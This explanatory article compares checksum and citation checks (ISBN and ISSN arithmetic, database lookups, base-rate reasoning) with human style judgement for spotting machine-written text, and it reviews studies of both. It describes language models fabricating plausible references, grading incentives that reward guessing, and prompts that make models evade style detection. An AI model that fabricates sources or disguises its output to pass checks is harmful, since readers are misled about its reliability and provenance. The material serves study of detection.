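# Finding machine-written text: checksum and citation checks compared with judging style

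## What each kind of check can establish

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. Teachers, editors and judges who want to know whether a machine wrote a text have two ways of looking for an answer. They can judge how the text reads, or they can test something in it that is right or wrong, such as a book number, a cited article or a claim credited to a source. Suppose an online encyclopedia carries this (invented) paragraph:

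> The Varnholt Canal linked the salt pans at Lesse with the coast. Some four hundred labourers dug it between 1781 and 1794, and it closed in 1868, after the railway took over the salt trade. (Source: H. Aldermann, *Salt and Water in the Northern Provinces*, 2009, p. 112, ISBN 978-0-7145-3826-1.)

A suspicious reader can ask three things about it:

1. Did a machine write it?
2. Does the book exist?
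3. Is the claim in the book?

Here the book does not exist. Even its ISBN, the standard number that identifies a book, fails a sum: the last digit is a check digit, which follows from the other twelve, and it ought to be 6. So page 112 cannot support the paragraph either. But none of this shows whether a person or a machine wrote it. (Nor does it show whether there was ever a canal. A true statement can carry a false reference.)

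People invented sources long before chatbots. In July 2007 a Wikipedia editor created an article on the "Bicholim conflict", a war that Portugal and the Maratha Empire supposedly fought in 1640 and 1641. Kolbe (2013) reported in *Hoaxes draw media attention; Sue Gardner's op-ed; Women of Wikipedia* that other editors approved it as a "Good Article" in October 2007 and that it kept the rating for five years. UPI (2013) reported that none of the books the article cited appeared to exist.

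A false reference can be an honest mistake. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, traced an article called "The art of writing a scientific article" to the author guidelines of Elsevier. The publisher had invented the article to show how a reference should look. By October 2017, the citation database Web of Science listed 398 references to it. Most came from conference papers, whose authors had apparently filled in a template and forgotten to delete the sample.

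Language models can cite correctly. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without web search. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of its responses, and in 54.6% it also got the journal, year and authors right. A search for nonexistent works would flag none of those real papers. It would also find nothing in a text without references, and models seldom add them unasked. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models questions without requesting sources, and the study's software found no formal citations in the 3,030 answers.

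A citation check can show that a source exists without showing that it supports the claim. Topaz and colleagues checked that each paper existed and that its details were right, but did not assess whether it supported the passage citing it, which they thought was a job for experts.

### Who checks, and what they examine

Checks for machine-written text differ in who does the checking, a person or software, and in what they examine, the style of the text or a checkable fact in it. Discussions often confuse these two distinctions.

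| | Examines style | Examines a checkable fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Person** | Style reading: judging from wording, structure and tone | Support check: reading the cited source to see whether it contains the claim. Existence check by hand: searching a catalogue for the work |
| **Software** | Style detector: scoring the wording, without checking any fact | Check digit: arithmetic on an identifier. Existence check by a reference checker: looking up a whole reference list |

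A mechanical check here means a fixed procedure applied to something checkable. It doesn't need a computer, since anyone can test an ISBN with a pencil. The Wikipedia editor who exposed the Bicholim hoax, under the name ShelfSkewed, was working through a category of articles with invalid ISBNs. ShelfSkewed then searched online for the article's sources and found only results that led back to the article itself. A comparison of humans with software would credit this discovery to human judgement and group ShelfSkewed with the reviewers who had read and approved the article in 2007, even though ShelfSkewed had examined something different, the ISBNs and sources.

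Some tools combine the two kinds of check. Naser trained a classifier to spot false references by their appearance, without looking them up. Real references in that data more often included "et al." (22% against 5%) and listed slightly more authors. Given one real and one false reference, the classifier would rank the false one as more suspect about 88% of the time. Because it judges style, it can only estimate whether a reference is real, which a search could settle. A reference checker can also use a language model. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, looked up references in a database and passed the doubtful ones to a model with web access. Two experts agreed with the automatic verdicts in 93% of 200 sampled cases.

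### Why a language model invents references

A language model without a search tool does not look anything up. It continues the text with pieces that are likely to come next, given its training. The form of a reference is easy to reproduce because the training text contains a vast number of examples: a few surnames, a year, a title in the vocabulary of the field, and a journal. But no pattern predicts which surnames belong with which title, so the model has to have retained that fact. If it hasn't, it will still produce something that looks like a reference.

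Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made this argument precise in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, where "hallucinate" means to produce plausible falsehoods. They start from the yes-or-no task of telling valid statements from plausible errors. Any model that generates text can also be used as a classifier for this task, because it gives each statement a probability. They prove that the model's rate of generated errors is at least roughly twice its rate of misclassification. Misclassification is high for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because a model has no way to distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones unless the right one was in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. As an illustration, they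 asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different incorrect title.

This explains errors about published works less well than errors about birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already pointed out that books and articles tend to appear more than once in training text, and that their theorem gives no reason for errors on such facts. Rarity probably still matters, since all ten models Naser tested did worse when asked for "recent" references than for "seminal" ones, which more documents mention. But rarity doesn't explain why a model that remembers a reference poorly produces one anyway.

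Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on grading. Most of the tests that developers use to compare models award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero, so training towards high scores rewards guessing. They propose deducting points for errors. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident. Ratings by people may also encourage guessing, according to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), because training on them can penalise admissions of ignorance and reward confident, well-formed replies. Fabrication is still avoidable. In the experiment by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests, saying it could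 not supply reliable details, and fabricated a reference in 10.2% of all its responses, the lowest rate of the 26 models. However, it fabricated a reference in 21.3% of the cases where it did answer.

Fabricated references are hard to spot by eye because each part looks right. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes surnames from the right field recombined into author lists that no paper has, respectable journals paired with titles they never printed, and titles that nearly paraphrase a real one. Author names are wrong most often. Chen and colleagues asked nine small and mid-sized models for fifteen references at a time, and every model got fewer than 14% of the author lists right. Among references to real papers, Topaz and colleagues found that the journal was right in 97.1% and the author list in 51.7%. The incorrect lists typically had the right first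 author followed by invented co-authors.

### Error rates and base rates

A false positive is a sound item that a test flags, and a false negative is a faulty item that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty. The base rate is the share of all examined items that are faulty.

What counts as an error depends on what the check is used to detect. The invalid ISBN in the Bicholim article was a true positive for a nonexistent book, but it would have been a false positive if someone had taken it as proof of machine writing.

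The measured rate of hallucinated references also depends on the cutoff score. Naser's software scored each reference from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched a database record, and counted any score below 80 as hallucinated. By that rule, the ten models had rates between 11.4% and 56.8%. With a cutoff of 65, the rates fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 80, and it classified 71 of them as real. So the extra references counted under the stricter cutoff were mostly garbled versions of real ones. They contain errors, but they aren't fabricated, because the works they cite exist.

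A style detector's false positives are easier to measure than its false negatives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran two commercial detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before the release of ChatGPT, so nearly any flag had to be a false positive. These were rare at the strictest setting, but for one detector they rose tenfold at looser settings. The study could not measure false negatives because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI.

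Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false accusations. The rule that governs this is short:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the base rate written as odds, so if 1 text in 100 is machine-written, they are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the test is to flag a machine-written text than a human-written one. The posterior odds are the odds that a flagged text is machine-written.

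If a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 essays, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and machine-written essays flags 95 of the machine-written ones. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 human essays, which is 495. Of the 590 flagged essays, 95 are machine-written, a precision of 16%. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The prior odds of 1 to 99, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19, give odds of 19 to 99. The other rows below apply the same detector to different sets of essays.

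| Share of essays that a machine wrote | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) warns that most readers take a detector's "98% AI-generated" for the probability that a machine wrote the text, which it need not be. A detector tuned on a collection that is half human and half machine can mislead badly in a class where few students cheat. Lawyers call a closely related mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. In an example from *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025), evidence with a likelihood ratio of 101 sounds damning, but combined with prior odds of 1 in 505 million it gives posterior odds of about 1 in 5 million.

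Strong enough evidence can overcome a low base rate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the example of a DNA match with a likelihood ratio of about a trillion, which far outweighs prior odds of one in a million. Style detectors provide much weaker evidence. Running a second detector helps less than it might seem to, because the likelihood ratios multiply only if the two detectors' errors are independent, and detectors that assess the same wording may well misjudge the same writers.

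Existence checks are also less precise when fabrications are rare. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how far the share of untraceable references had risen above its level before language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository for the social sciences, law and the humanities. Suppose a reference checker catches every one of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 10,000 arXiv references it would flag 39 fabrications and about 100 sound entries, so 28% of its flags would be correct. On SSRN, 66% would be correct. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the excess across the whole population. They don't label single references, because some were untraceable before chatbots existed.

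Someone can clear most of the false alarms among those 139 flagged references by looking up each work in a library catalogue or on the journal's own site, but a student flagged by a style detector has no comparable source to check.

### What "outperform" could mean

The claim that mechanical checks outperform judging style could mean that they make fewer errors or that they take less time per text. Error rates can be compared directly only when two tests answer the same question, and a checker that is right about 99% of references does not identify who wrote a text. The time needed also varies among checks. Verifying a check digit takes a moment, and Naser's software took a median of 1.2 seconds per citation to query its databases, but checking whether a cited book supports a claim may take a person an afternoon.

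A check can also be better because it gives reasons that another person can confirm. An accused writer can refute the claim that no library holds a cited book by producing a copy, but the claim that a text reads like a machine wrote it is hard to refute.

Finally, a check may find a fault that matters whoever wrote the text. Kolbe noted that after Wikipedia deleted the Bicholim article, copies survived on dozens of websites and in books on sale at Barnes & Noble. A person had invented the war the article described, but readers of the copies were misled just as they would have been if a machine had invented it.

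## Why invented book numbers fail an arithmetic test

The imaginary book on the Varnholt Canal had the ISBN 978-0-7145-3826-1, which ends in the wrong digit. ISBNs assigned since 2007 have thirteen digits and older ones have ten, and each length has its own rule for the last digit.

The International ISBN Agency's *ISBN Users' Manual* (2017) gives the rule for thirteen digits. Multiply the digits alternately by 1 and 3, starting with 1, and add up the products. In a valid number the total is divisible by 10. Here is the sum for 978-0-306-40615-7:

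| | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 9 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Weight | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 9 | 21 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 1 | 15 | 7 |

The products add up to 100, so the number passes. If a typist types a 5 instead of the 4, the eighth product rises from 12 to 15, the total becomes 103, and the number fails. The products for the canal book's number add up to 115, so it fails.

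In a ten-digit ISBN, each digit is multiplied by a weight, from 10 for the first digit down to 1 for the last, and the products must add up to a multiple of 11. The ten-digit form of the same example is 0-306-40615-2. Its products are 0, 27, 0, 42, 24, 0, 24, 3, 10 and 2, which add up to 132, or 12 × 11. Sometimes the last digit has to be ten, which is written as X, so some older ISBNs end in that letter.

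### What the check digit was for

The check digit in book numbers dates from the late 1960s, when publishers and booksellers were starting to process orders by computer and people were copying the numbers by hand. It was not designed to expose invented books. The Library of Congress' *Calculating the check digit* (2010), an excerpt from the manual for journal numbers, states that the similar digit in those numbers is meant to guard against transcription mistakes.

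The ISBN-13 checksum catches any error in a single digit. The weighted sum of a valid number's digits is a multiple of 10. Changing one digit by 1 to 9 changes the sum by that amount or three times that amount, and neither is ever a multiple of 10.

Swapped digits are harder to catch. Swapping two adjacent digits changes the total by twice the difference between them, which is a multiple of 10 whenever they differ by 5. In the example above, swapping the adjacent 6 and 1 gives 978-0-306-40165-7, which totals 90 and passes. Of the 90 possible ordered pairs of unequal digits, 10 differ by 5, so the test misses about one in nine swaps of adjacent digits. It also misses every swap of digits two places apart, because they carry the same weight. For example, 978-0-603-40615-7 still adds up to 100.

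The older rule has neither gap. All ten weights differ and 11 is a prime number, so swapping any two unequal digits changes the remainder. Swapping the 6 and 1 in the ten-digit example gives 127, which fails because it isn't a multiple of 11. The book trade gave up this protection to make ISBNs compatible with the thirteen-digit barcodes on other goods, which can't include an X.

### How often a guess passes

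The last digit of an ISBN-13 is calculated from the first twelve, so only one of the ten possible digits is correct. A number invented without doing the calculation therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of passing. An ISBN-10 can end in any of the ten digits or an X, so the chance is 1 in 11.

An invented ISBN passes the check about a tenth of the time if its guessed last digit has no connection with the correct one, even if the guess isn't random. For example, a model that ended every invented ISBN in 7 would still pass at that rate, because 7 is the correct last digit about a tenth of the time.

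An invented ISBN-13 has a 10% chance of passing, which is a substantial false negative rate for one reference. But the chance that every invented number in a list passes shrinks quickly as the list grows. It is 1 in 100 for two ISBN-13s and 1 in 100,000 for five (1 in 161,051 for five ISBN-10s).

Multiplying the chances like this assumes that each guess is independent of the others, which is not always true. If a text repeats one invented number five times, that counts as only one test. Numbers made by altering a single digit of a real ISBN always fail. The most serious exception is a writer who has a method for getting the check digit right, because then all the numbers pass. If one invented list in ten comes from a program that computes check digits and the rest come from guessing, about one list in ten will pass in full, however many books it contains.

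### Why language models tend to miss the sum

Most of an ISBN is easy to imitate. Nearly all thirteen-digit ISBNs begin with 978, usually followed by a 0 or 1 for books in English and a 3 for books in German, and the next few digits identify a publisher. A model can learn these patterns from examples because each involves only a few neighbouring digits, but the last digit depends on all twelve others. If the model fails to account for just one of them, and that digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, then all ten possible last digits remain equally likely, even if the model has summed the other eleven correctly.

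Theorists have studied a simpler version of this task, called parity, which is deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. As with a check digit, changing any single item changes the answer. Transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, have trouble learning parity on long strings. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) recounts Hahn and Rofin's explanation that a transformer can represent such a function only with internal settings so finely balanced that a small disturbance ruins the result, and that training doesn't find these settings in practice.

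The task becomes much easier when the network writes out intermediate steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better guarantee for learning parity with written steps than for learning it in a single pass. For an ISBN, the steps would be the thirteen products and a running total. But a model composing a bibliography normally goes straight from the title to the number, as the bibliographies in its training text do.

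This theory gives us reason to expect the failures, but it doesn't prove that they must happen. Its results concern long inputs, and an ISBN's check digit is calculated from only twelve digits. A large model could conceivably learn the ISBN rule well enough to apply it in one pass, so we need experiments to find out whether models can.

In *Synthetic Test Data Generation Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Behjati, Arisholm and colleagues (2024) trained a network to write artificial records for testing Norway's population register. Each record began with an eleven-digit personal number, made up of a birth date, some further digits, and two check digits based on division by 11. The network wrote one character at a time and got the dates almost entirely right. But only 169 of its 20,772 distinct personal numbers were valid, and 20,497 were wrong solely in their check digits. Guessing both digits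 should succeed once in 121 attempts, which would give about 172 valid numbers, so the network had learned essentially nothing about the check-digit rule. It was tiny by current standards, with under a million adjustable values, and of an older type than the transformer.

Mathias Schindler scanned Wikipedia for broken ISBNs, and the abstract of his talk, *AI-generated content in Wikipedia* (Chaos Computer Club, 2025), reports that models often get ISBN checksums wrong. The abstract gives no rate, and no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured one by asking current models for ISBNs and counting the wrong check digits.

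The closest test used medical codes. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read hospital discharge summaries and label the conditions and procedures with codes from SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary whose codes end in a check digit. When the models worked from memory, between 11% and 19% of all the codes they wrote did not exist. Counting each distinct code only once, the range is 19% to 55%, because the models repeated real codes more often than invented ones.

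These figures show that strong models from late 2025 and early 2026 still got many identifiers wrong when they worked from memory. The figures don't give a failure rate for check digits, because they also count as errors withdrawn codes and codes from other countries' editions of SNOMED CT, even though those codes have correct check digits. The rate for ISBNs might also differ, since SNOMED CT uses a more elaborate formula and its codes appear in different kinds of text.

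### How a false reference can still pass

One invented number in ten passes by luck. A number can also pass because the model has memorised a real ISBN, which is most likely for a book that many catalogues and shops list. The memorised ISBN may be the right one for the cited book, but it passes even if it belongs to a different book, which makes the reference false.

Born and colleagues measured something close to this second case in one version of their task, where they marked the exact phrases to be coded. About 86% of the codes that Claude Opus 4.6 supplied existed, but only 52% of those existing codes were right for their phrases. For GPT-5.2, 35% of the existing codes were right. The answer key came partly from the researchers' own commercial software, which may make the models look worse than they were. A check digit would not have exposed any of the existing but wrong codes, because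 each was a valid code for something else.

It is hard to predict which numbers a model has memorised. Born and colleagues expected rarer medical concepts to produce more invented codes, but found a correlation of only −0.04. However, they measured how often each concept came up in 100,000 discharge summaries, which may be a poor guide to how often its code appeared in the models' training text.

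Lookup tools prevent most invented numbers. When Born and colleagues gave the models five codes to choose from for each phrase, GPT-5.2 invented none and the two Claude models invented one each. A chatbot that searches a library catalogue before citing a book can likewise copy the ISBN.

A program can also produce a valid book number without a real book. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes software that hides personal details from chatbots by replacing them with realistic substitutes. For an American bank routing number, the software computes nine digits that satisfy the official checksum, so the fake passes any format check. The ISBN rule is no harder, and a current model can apply it too if it writes out the multiplication. The test can therefore catch an invented reference only if whoever made it up didn't calculate the check digit.

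An invented number that passes the arithmetic test by luck or calculation may still be invalid. According to the International ISBN Agency's manual, some combinations of country or language group and publisher are not valid, so the number can fall in a block that no agency ever issued. The agency's free online register covers more than a million publisher prefixes, so a reader can check whether the prefix belongs to the publisher named in the reference. A mismatch may have an innocent explanation, since publishers buy one another and old numbers stay in use.

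### Real books with invalid numbers

A book can be real even if its number fails the test. The simplest innocent explanation is a typing mistake in the reference, but sometimes the publisher printed the number wrong and the writer copied it accurately.

Libraries meet invalid ISBNs often enough to have rules for them. The Library of Congress' *020* (2013), the part of its cataloguing format that deals with ISBNs, calls a number "structurally invalid" if its length, structure or check digit is wrong. Cataloguers keep the number in the record, in a place for cancelled and invalid numbers. One sample record holds two ISBNs. The paperback's, 0835200019, has a weighted total of 154, which is 14 × 11. The other, 0835200028, totals 155 and fails because its last digit should have been 7. If a writer cited that edition and copied its number exactly, the citation would fail the test.

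The German National Library (DNB) records invalid ISBNs in a separate field, number 2009, which DNB's *2009* (2022) describes. In one example, the invalid number is 978-89425-311-0, which lacks the 3 for German-language books, and the record gives the correct number beside it. In another, the cataloguer notes that the correct ISBN cannot be established. Under the library's instructions that applied until March 2022, the system tested each number entered in the normal field and displayed an error message if it failed. The cataloguer then recorded the printed number in the field for invalid ISBNs.

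If an ISBN fails the test, a reader should search a catalogue for both the title and the number exactly as given. Many catalogues index invalid ISBNs, and a match shows that the reference was not invented.

Publishers also print valid numbers on the wrong books. Scholastic printed 0-590-76484-5 on both a 1990 novel based on the video game *Ninja Gaiden* and a 1997 book called *Wacky Laws*. The number passes the arithmetic test, but a reader who looks it up to check one of the books may find the other. Both libraries' formats provide for numbers that are correct in form but wrong for the book.

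### Identifiers with and without a check digit

The same arithmetic works for some other identifiers in scholarly writing, such as the ISSN, which identifies a journal or other serial, and the ORCID iD, which identifies a researcher. But the two most common identifiers in references to articles, the DOI and the PMID, have no general check digit.

| Identifier | What it identifies | Rule for the last character | Chance that a guess passes |
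|---|---|---|---|
| ISBN-13 | One edition of a book | Weights 1 and 3, total divisible by 10 | 1 in 10 |
| ISBN-10 | One edition of a book, before 2007 | Weights 10 to 1, total divisible by 11 | 1 in 11 |
| ISSN | A journal or other serial | Weights 8 to 1, total divisible by 11 | 1 in 11 |
| ORCID iD | A researcher | Repeated doubling, then division by 11 | 1 in 11 |
| DOI | Mostly articles | None | Lookup only |
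| PMID | An entry in PubMed | None | Lookup only |

The Library of Congress gives 0317-8471 as an example of an ISSN. The first seven digits, multiplied by their weights, add up to 120. The next multiple of 11 is 121, so the last digit is 1. Passing is weaker evidence for an article than for a book, because an invented article can carry the true ISSN of a real journal.

A DOI consists of a prefix for the registrant and a suffix that the registrant chooses, so it normally has no check digit to test. (Some DOIs for books contain an ISBN, which a reader can test separately.) The only general test is to look the DOI up. The lookup returns an error if the DOI is unregistered, and otherwise leads to a record that the reader can compare with the reference.

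PMIDs need more careful checking because PubMed numbers its entries in sequence. An invented PMID of the usual length will often belong to a real article on an unrelated subject. A checker that confirms only that the number exists would approve it, so catching the fake depends on comparing the cited title and authors with the PubMed entry.

### How much one failed ISBN proves

We can apply the odds rule from the previous section to a failed ISBN if the question is whether someone invented the number. An invented ISBN-13 fails 90% of the time if whoever invented it guessed the last digit. Genuine references also sometimes fail because of a slip or a misprint. No measured rate is available for these failures, so we assume 2% for illustration. The likelihood ratio is then 90/2, or 45.

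If 1 ISBN in 100 is invented, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the posterior odds are 45 to 99, which means a 31% chance that the failed number is an invention. The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Assumed failure rate of genuine ISBNs | Chance of invention if 1% of ISBNs are invented | Chance of invention if 10% are invented |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 65% | 95% |
| 2% | 31% | 83% |
| 5% | 15% | 67% |

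None of these figures is the chance that a machine wrote the text, because random digits typed by a person also fail the test nine times in ten.

Several failures in one list are much stronger evidence than one. If each genuine reference has the assumed 2% chance of an innocent error, at least one fails in about 10% of genuine lists of five, but four or more fail in fewer than one in a million. When all five numbers are guessed, four or more fail 92% of the time.

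That comparison again requires errors to be independent, but people can make the same mistake throughout a list. Someone updating an old bibliography might put 978 in front of each ten-digit ISBN without changing the last digit. Most of the resulting numbers fail, just as invented ones do. The example book would become 978-0-306-40615-2, which totals 95. This mistake is easy to recognise because the number passes the ten-digit rule once the 978 is removed.

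A single mistyped digit takes a little longer to trace. Each digit in a failed ISBN-13 has exactly one replacement that would make the checksum valid. If the 978 prefix is correct, there are ten candidates to look up. If one of them belongs to the cited book, the writer almost certainly mistyped a digit.

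## Experiments on people who judge text by its style

People who judge text by its style often disagree, whereas everyone who calculates an ISBN checksum correctly gets the same answer. In experiments, some readers recognise machine-written text almost every time, while others do no better than chance.

### Five readers who were almost always right

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, ran five experiments with 60 English non-fiction articles each. Half the articles came from American publications such as *National Geographic* and the *New York Times*. For each of these, a language model wrote a counterpart, usually 600 to 800 words long, from the same title and subtitle. Readers judged each article separately, without its title, and explained every decision in a paragraph. The experiments produced 1,790 judgements.

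The first experiment used articles by GPT-4o. Four readers who did not use chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and 52% of the human ones, so their labels barely distinguished the two. A fifth reader, who edited chatbot text every day, labeled almost every article correctly. To find more people like this reader, the researchers recruited ten professional editors and writers who often used language models and tested them on five articles that most of the first group had misjudged. Five of the ten got at least four right, and four of those went on to score at least 90% on the full set. These four and the fifth reader formed the panel of "experts" for all five experiments.

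The panel's majority vote was wrong about one of 300 articles, a machine-written article that was judged to be human-written. Based on the published rates, individual members were right about 91% of the time on average, and one missed about 40% of the machine-written articles.

Voting explains most of the difference. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five readers misjudge the same article. If each reader is wrong 9% of the time and their errors are independent, that happens with about 0.6% of articles, or two in 300. The errors may have been fairly independent here, because the readers paid attention to different things, such as names or whether quotations sounded natural. Voting helps weak readers much less, since five people who are each right 55% of the time reach only 59% together.

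Six of the ten experienced candidates did not make the panel, although the trial articles were hard. Frequent use of ChatGPT may therefore not be enough to make someone a good detector, despite what the study's title suggests. Scores on the first 60 articles helped decide who counted as an expert, so the other 240 are the fairer test. The panel's vote was wrong on one of those 240, which was its only error.

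When the panel voted, it accused none of the 150 human articles, but its false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, if a machine wrote only 1 text in 100, about two accusations in three would be wrong. The method is also slow. Panel members read 8 to 12 articles an hour, so a vote on one article takes about half an hour of combined reading time and costs about $14 at the rates Russell and colleagues paid.

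### Specialists in nine languages

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested 19 language technology researchers, from final-year undergraduates to postdocs, who all knew chatbot text well and read in their native languages. Their average accuracy in telling machine-written text from human-written text was 87.6% across nearly 9,000 examples from 16 datasets in nine languages.

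Accuracy varied widely between datasets. It was 100% for Russian news, but 50.7% for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50.1% for Arabic tweets, both no better than guessing. Many datasets had only one reader, so a score may reflect that person's ability as much as the difficulty of the texts.

Most of the tasks were also easier than judging a single essay, as a teacher must, because the readers usually saw two texts and knew that a person had written exactly one of them. The only tasks with single texts were the Arabic tweets and a set of Russian academic summaries, where accuracy was 80%. But three readers averaged 97% without that knowledge, on pairs of Chinese student essays where a person might have written both, one or neither.

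### Larger groups with weaker results

In *TURING* (2026), Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues had 214 participants label 500 texts from ten genres as human or machine-written. Half of the texts were written by humans. Of the 7,943 judgements that passed a quality check, about 59% were correct. Two detection tools reached 88% on the same texts. The participants leaned slightly towards answering "human", and practice during the experiment made almost no difference.

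*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, who used a slider to rate news fragments from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Average ratings for human and machine-written fragments were almost identical, and the researchers concluded that people cannot tell the two apart. The evidence is weak for a study with this many participants, because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written and only around 46 of the ratings would have concerned human text. With so few, the study could have missed a modest ability to tell them apart, though probably not one as strong as that of Russell's panel. The published counts are also inconsistent, since the paper reports that each person rated at least five fragments, which would have produced more than 5,000 ratings.

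In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of passages of about 100 words, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who were told the right answer after each pair answered correctly 65.1% of the time on average, compared with 55.4% for those who were not.

Professional translators can also struggle to identify machine-written text. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) gave translators in Milan three Italian short stories, two by ChatGPT and one that Alberto Moravia published in 1954. Of the 68 who scored all three, 11 clearly separated the human story from the others, and 9 separated them just as clearly but mistook the human story for machine-written text and the others for human. Farrell calculates that guessing would produce 11 or more successes only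 about 2.5% of the time, so some of the translators probably could tell the difference. However, that probability rises to 13% if they assumed that a person had written at least one story.

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 recent studies of text, images and voices and found people generally unreliable at recognising machine-made material. Only 2 of the 24 results for text were clearly above chance. That count understates some readers' ability, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of readers rather than the number of judgements. For example, two admissions raters in a study by Goodman and colleagues recognised 97% and 99% of machine-written application statements, but their result doesn't count as clearly above chance because there were only two of them.

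| Experiment | Readers | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 5 screened frequent users | English articles, judged singly | 91% individually, 99.7% by vote |
| Russell and colleagues | 4 others | The first 60 of those articles | About 52% |
| Wang and colleagues | 19 specialists | Nine languages, mostly in pairs | 87.6% |
| Milička and colleagues | 254 Czech speakers | 100-word passages in pairs | 55.4%, or 65.1% with feedback |
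| Kalashnikova and colleagues | 214 participants | Ten genres | About 59% |
| Farrell | 68 translators | Three Italian stories | 11 right, 9 reversed |
| Loth and colleagues | 1,054 participants | News fragments | No measurable ability |

### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation is that readers differ in skill. In Russell's first experiment, both groups judged the same 60 articles, so length, genre and model can't explain the gap between 52% and the panel's 95%. The source of that skill is less clear. One of the four poor readers used chatbots daily, though not for writing, and Milička and colleagues found no link between accuracy and how often people used AI.

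People may get better at spotting machine-written text by reading a lot of it while knowing that a machine wrote it, as editors of chatbot drafts do. The benefit of feedback in the Czech experiment fits this idea. Short lessons seem to help less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes earlier work in which training raised accuracy on text by GPT-3, a model from 2020, to only about 55%.

Length may also matter, since tweets and 100-word passages contain few clues. But Farrell's stories were 1,300 to 1,800 words long and still misled most of the translators. Isolating the effect of length would require giving readers shorter and longer extracts from the same texts, which none of these experiments appears to have done.

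There is better evidence that genre affects accuracy. Readers judged Vietnamese news with 80.3% accuracy and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles with 50.7%. Wang and colleagues think models imitate Wikipedia well because their training text contains so much of it.

The age of the models explains little of the disagreement. The most successful readers and some of the least successful judged texts by GPT-4o, and Loth's participants found small, older models no easier to recognise. Age does limit how far the results apply today, because most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. However, none of the five members of Russell's panel had seen text by a reasoning model like o1-pro before, and four of them recognised at least 90% of o1-pro's articles.

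After their first round, Wang's readers wrote new instructions telling the models to avoid the patterns that had revealed their writing as machine-made. When the same readers judged the new texts, from 13 of the datasets, their average accuracy fell to 72.5%. Russell and colleagues also paid their panel to list clues, then told o1-pro to avoid them. The panel's vote still caught all 30 disguised articles, but one member caught none.

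Expecting a machine can also help people detect one. In an experiment by Kober and colleagues that Ramos reviewed, people who knew that their chat partner might be an AI identified it with 85% accuracy, compared with 52% for those who had not been warned. In nearly all the experiments above, researchers told readers to look for machine text, so the results may overestimate how often people notice it unprompted.

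### Clues that hold up and clues that mislead

Russell's panel mentioned vocabulary in 53% of its explanations and sentence structure in 36%. Its members had learned to distrust words such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant". They also noticed sentences built on "not only ... but also", examples that always came in threes, and vaguely optimistic endings. The less experienced readers also looked at vocabulary, but they suspected any fancy or unusual word, whereas the panel knew which words models overuse.

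Wang and colleagues found that human texts contained more concrete detail, such as exact dates, named people and web links, and varied more in length, structure and mood. Some of their other clues may come from how the researchers prepared the texts. Machine-written samples often had bullet points and formatting marks, while the human ones were plain blocks of text, possibly because conversion had removed their formatting. A reader who relied on that difference might do worse on texts that people pasted into an email.

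Farrell judged that plot contradictions and low variation in sentence length and structure were among the most reliable clues in the Italian stories. In one ChatGPT story, a character knocks at a door and a doorbell rings, a contradiction that only two of the translators noticed.

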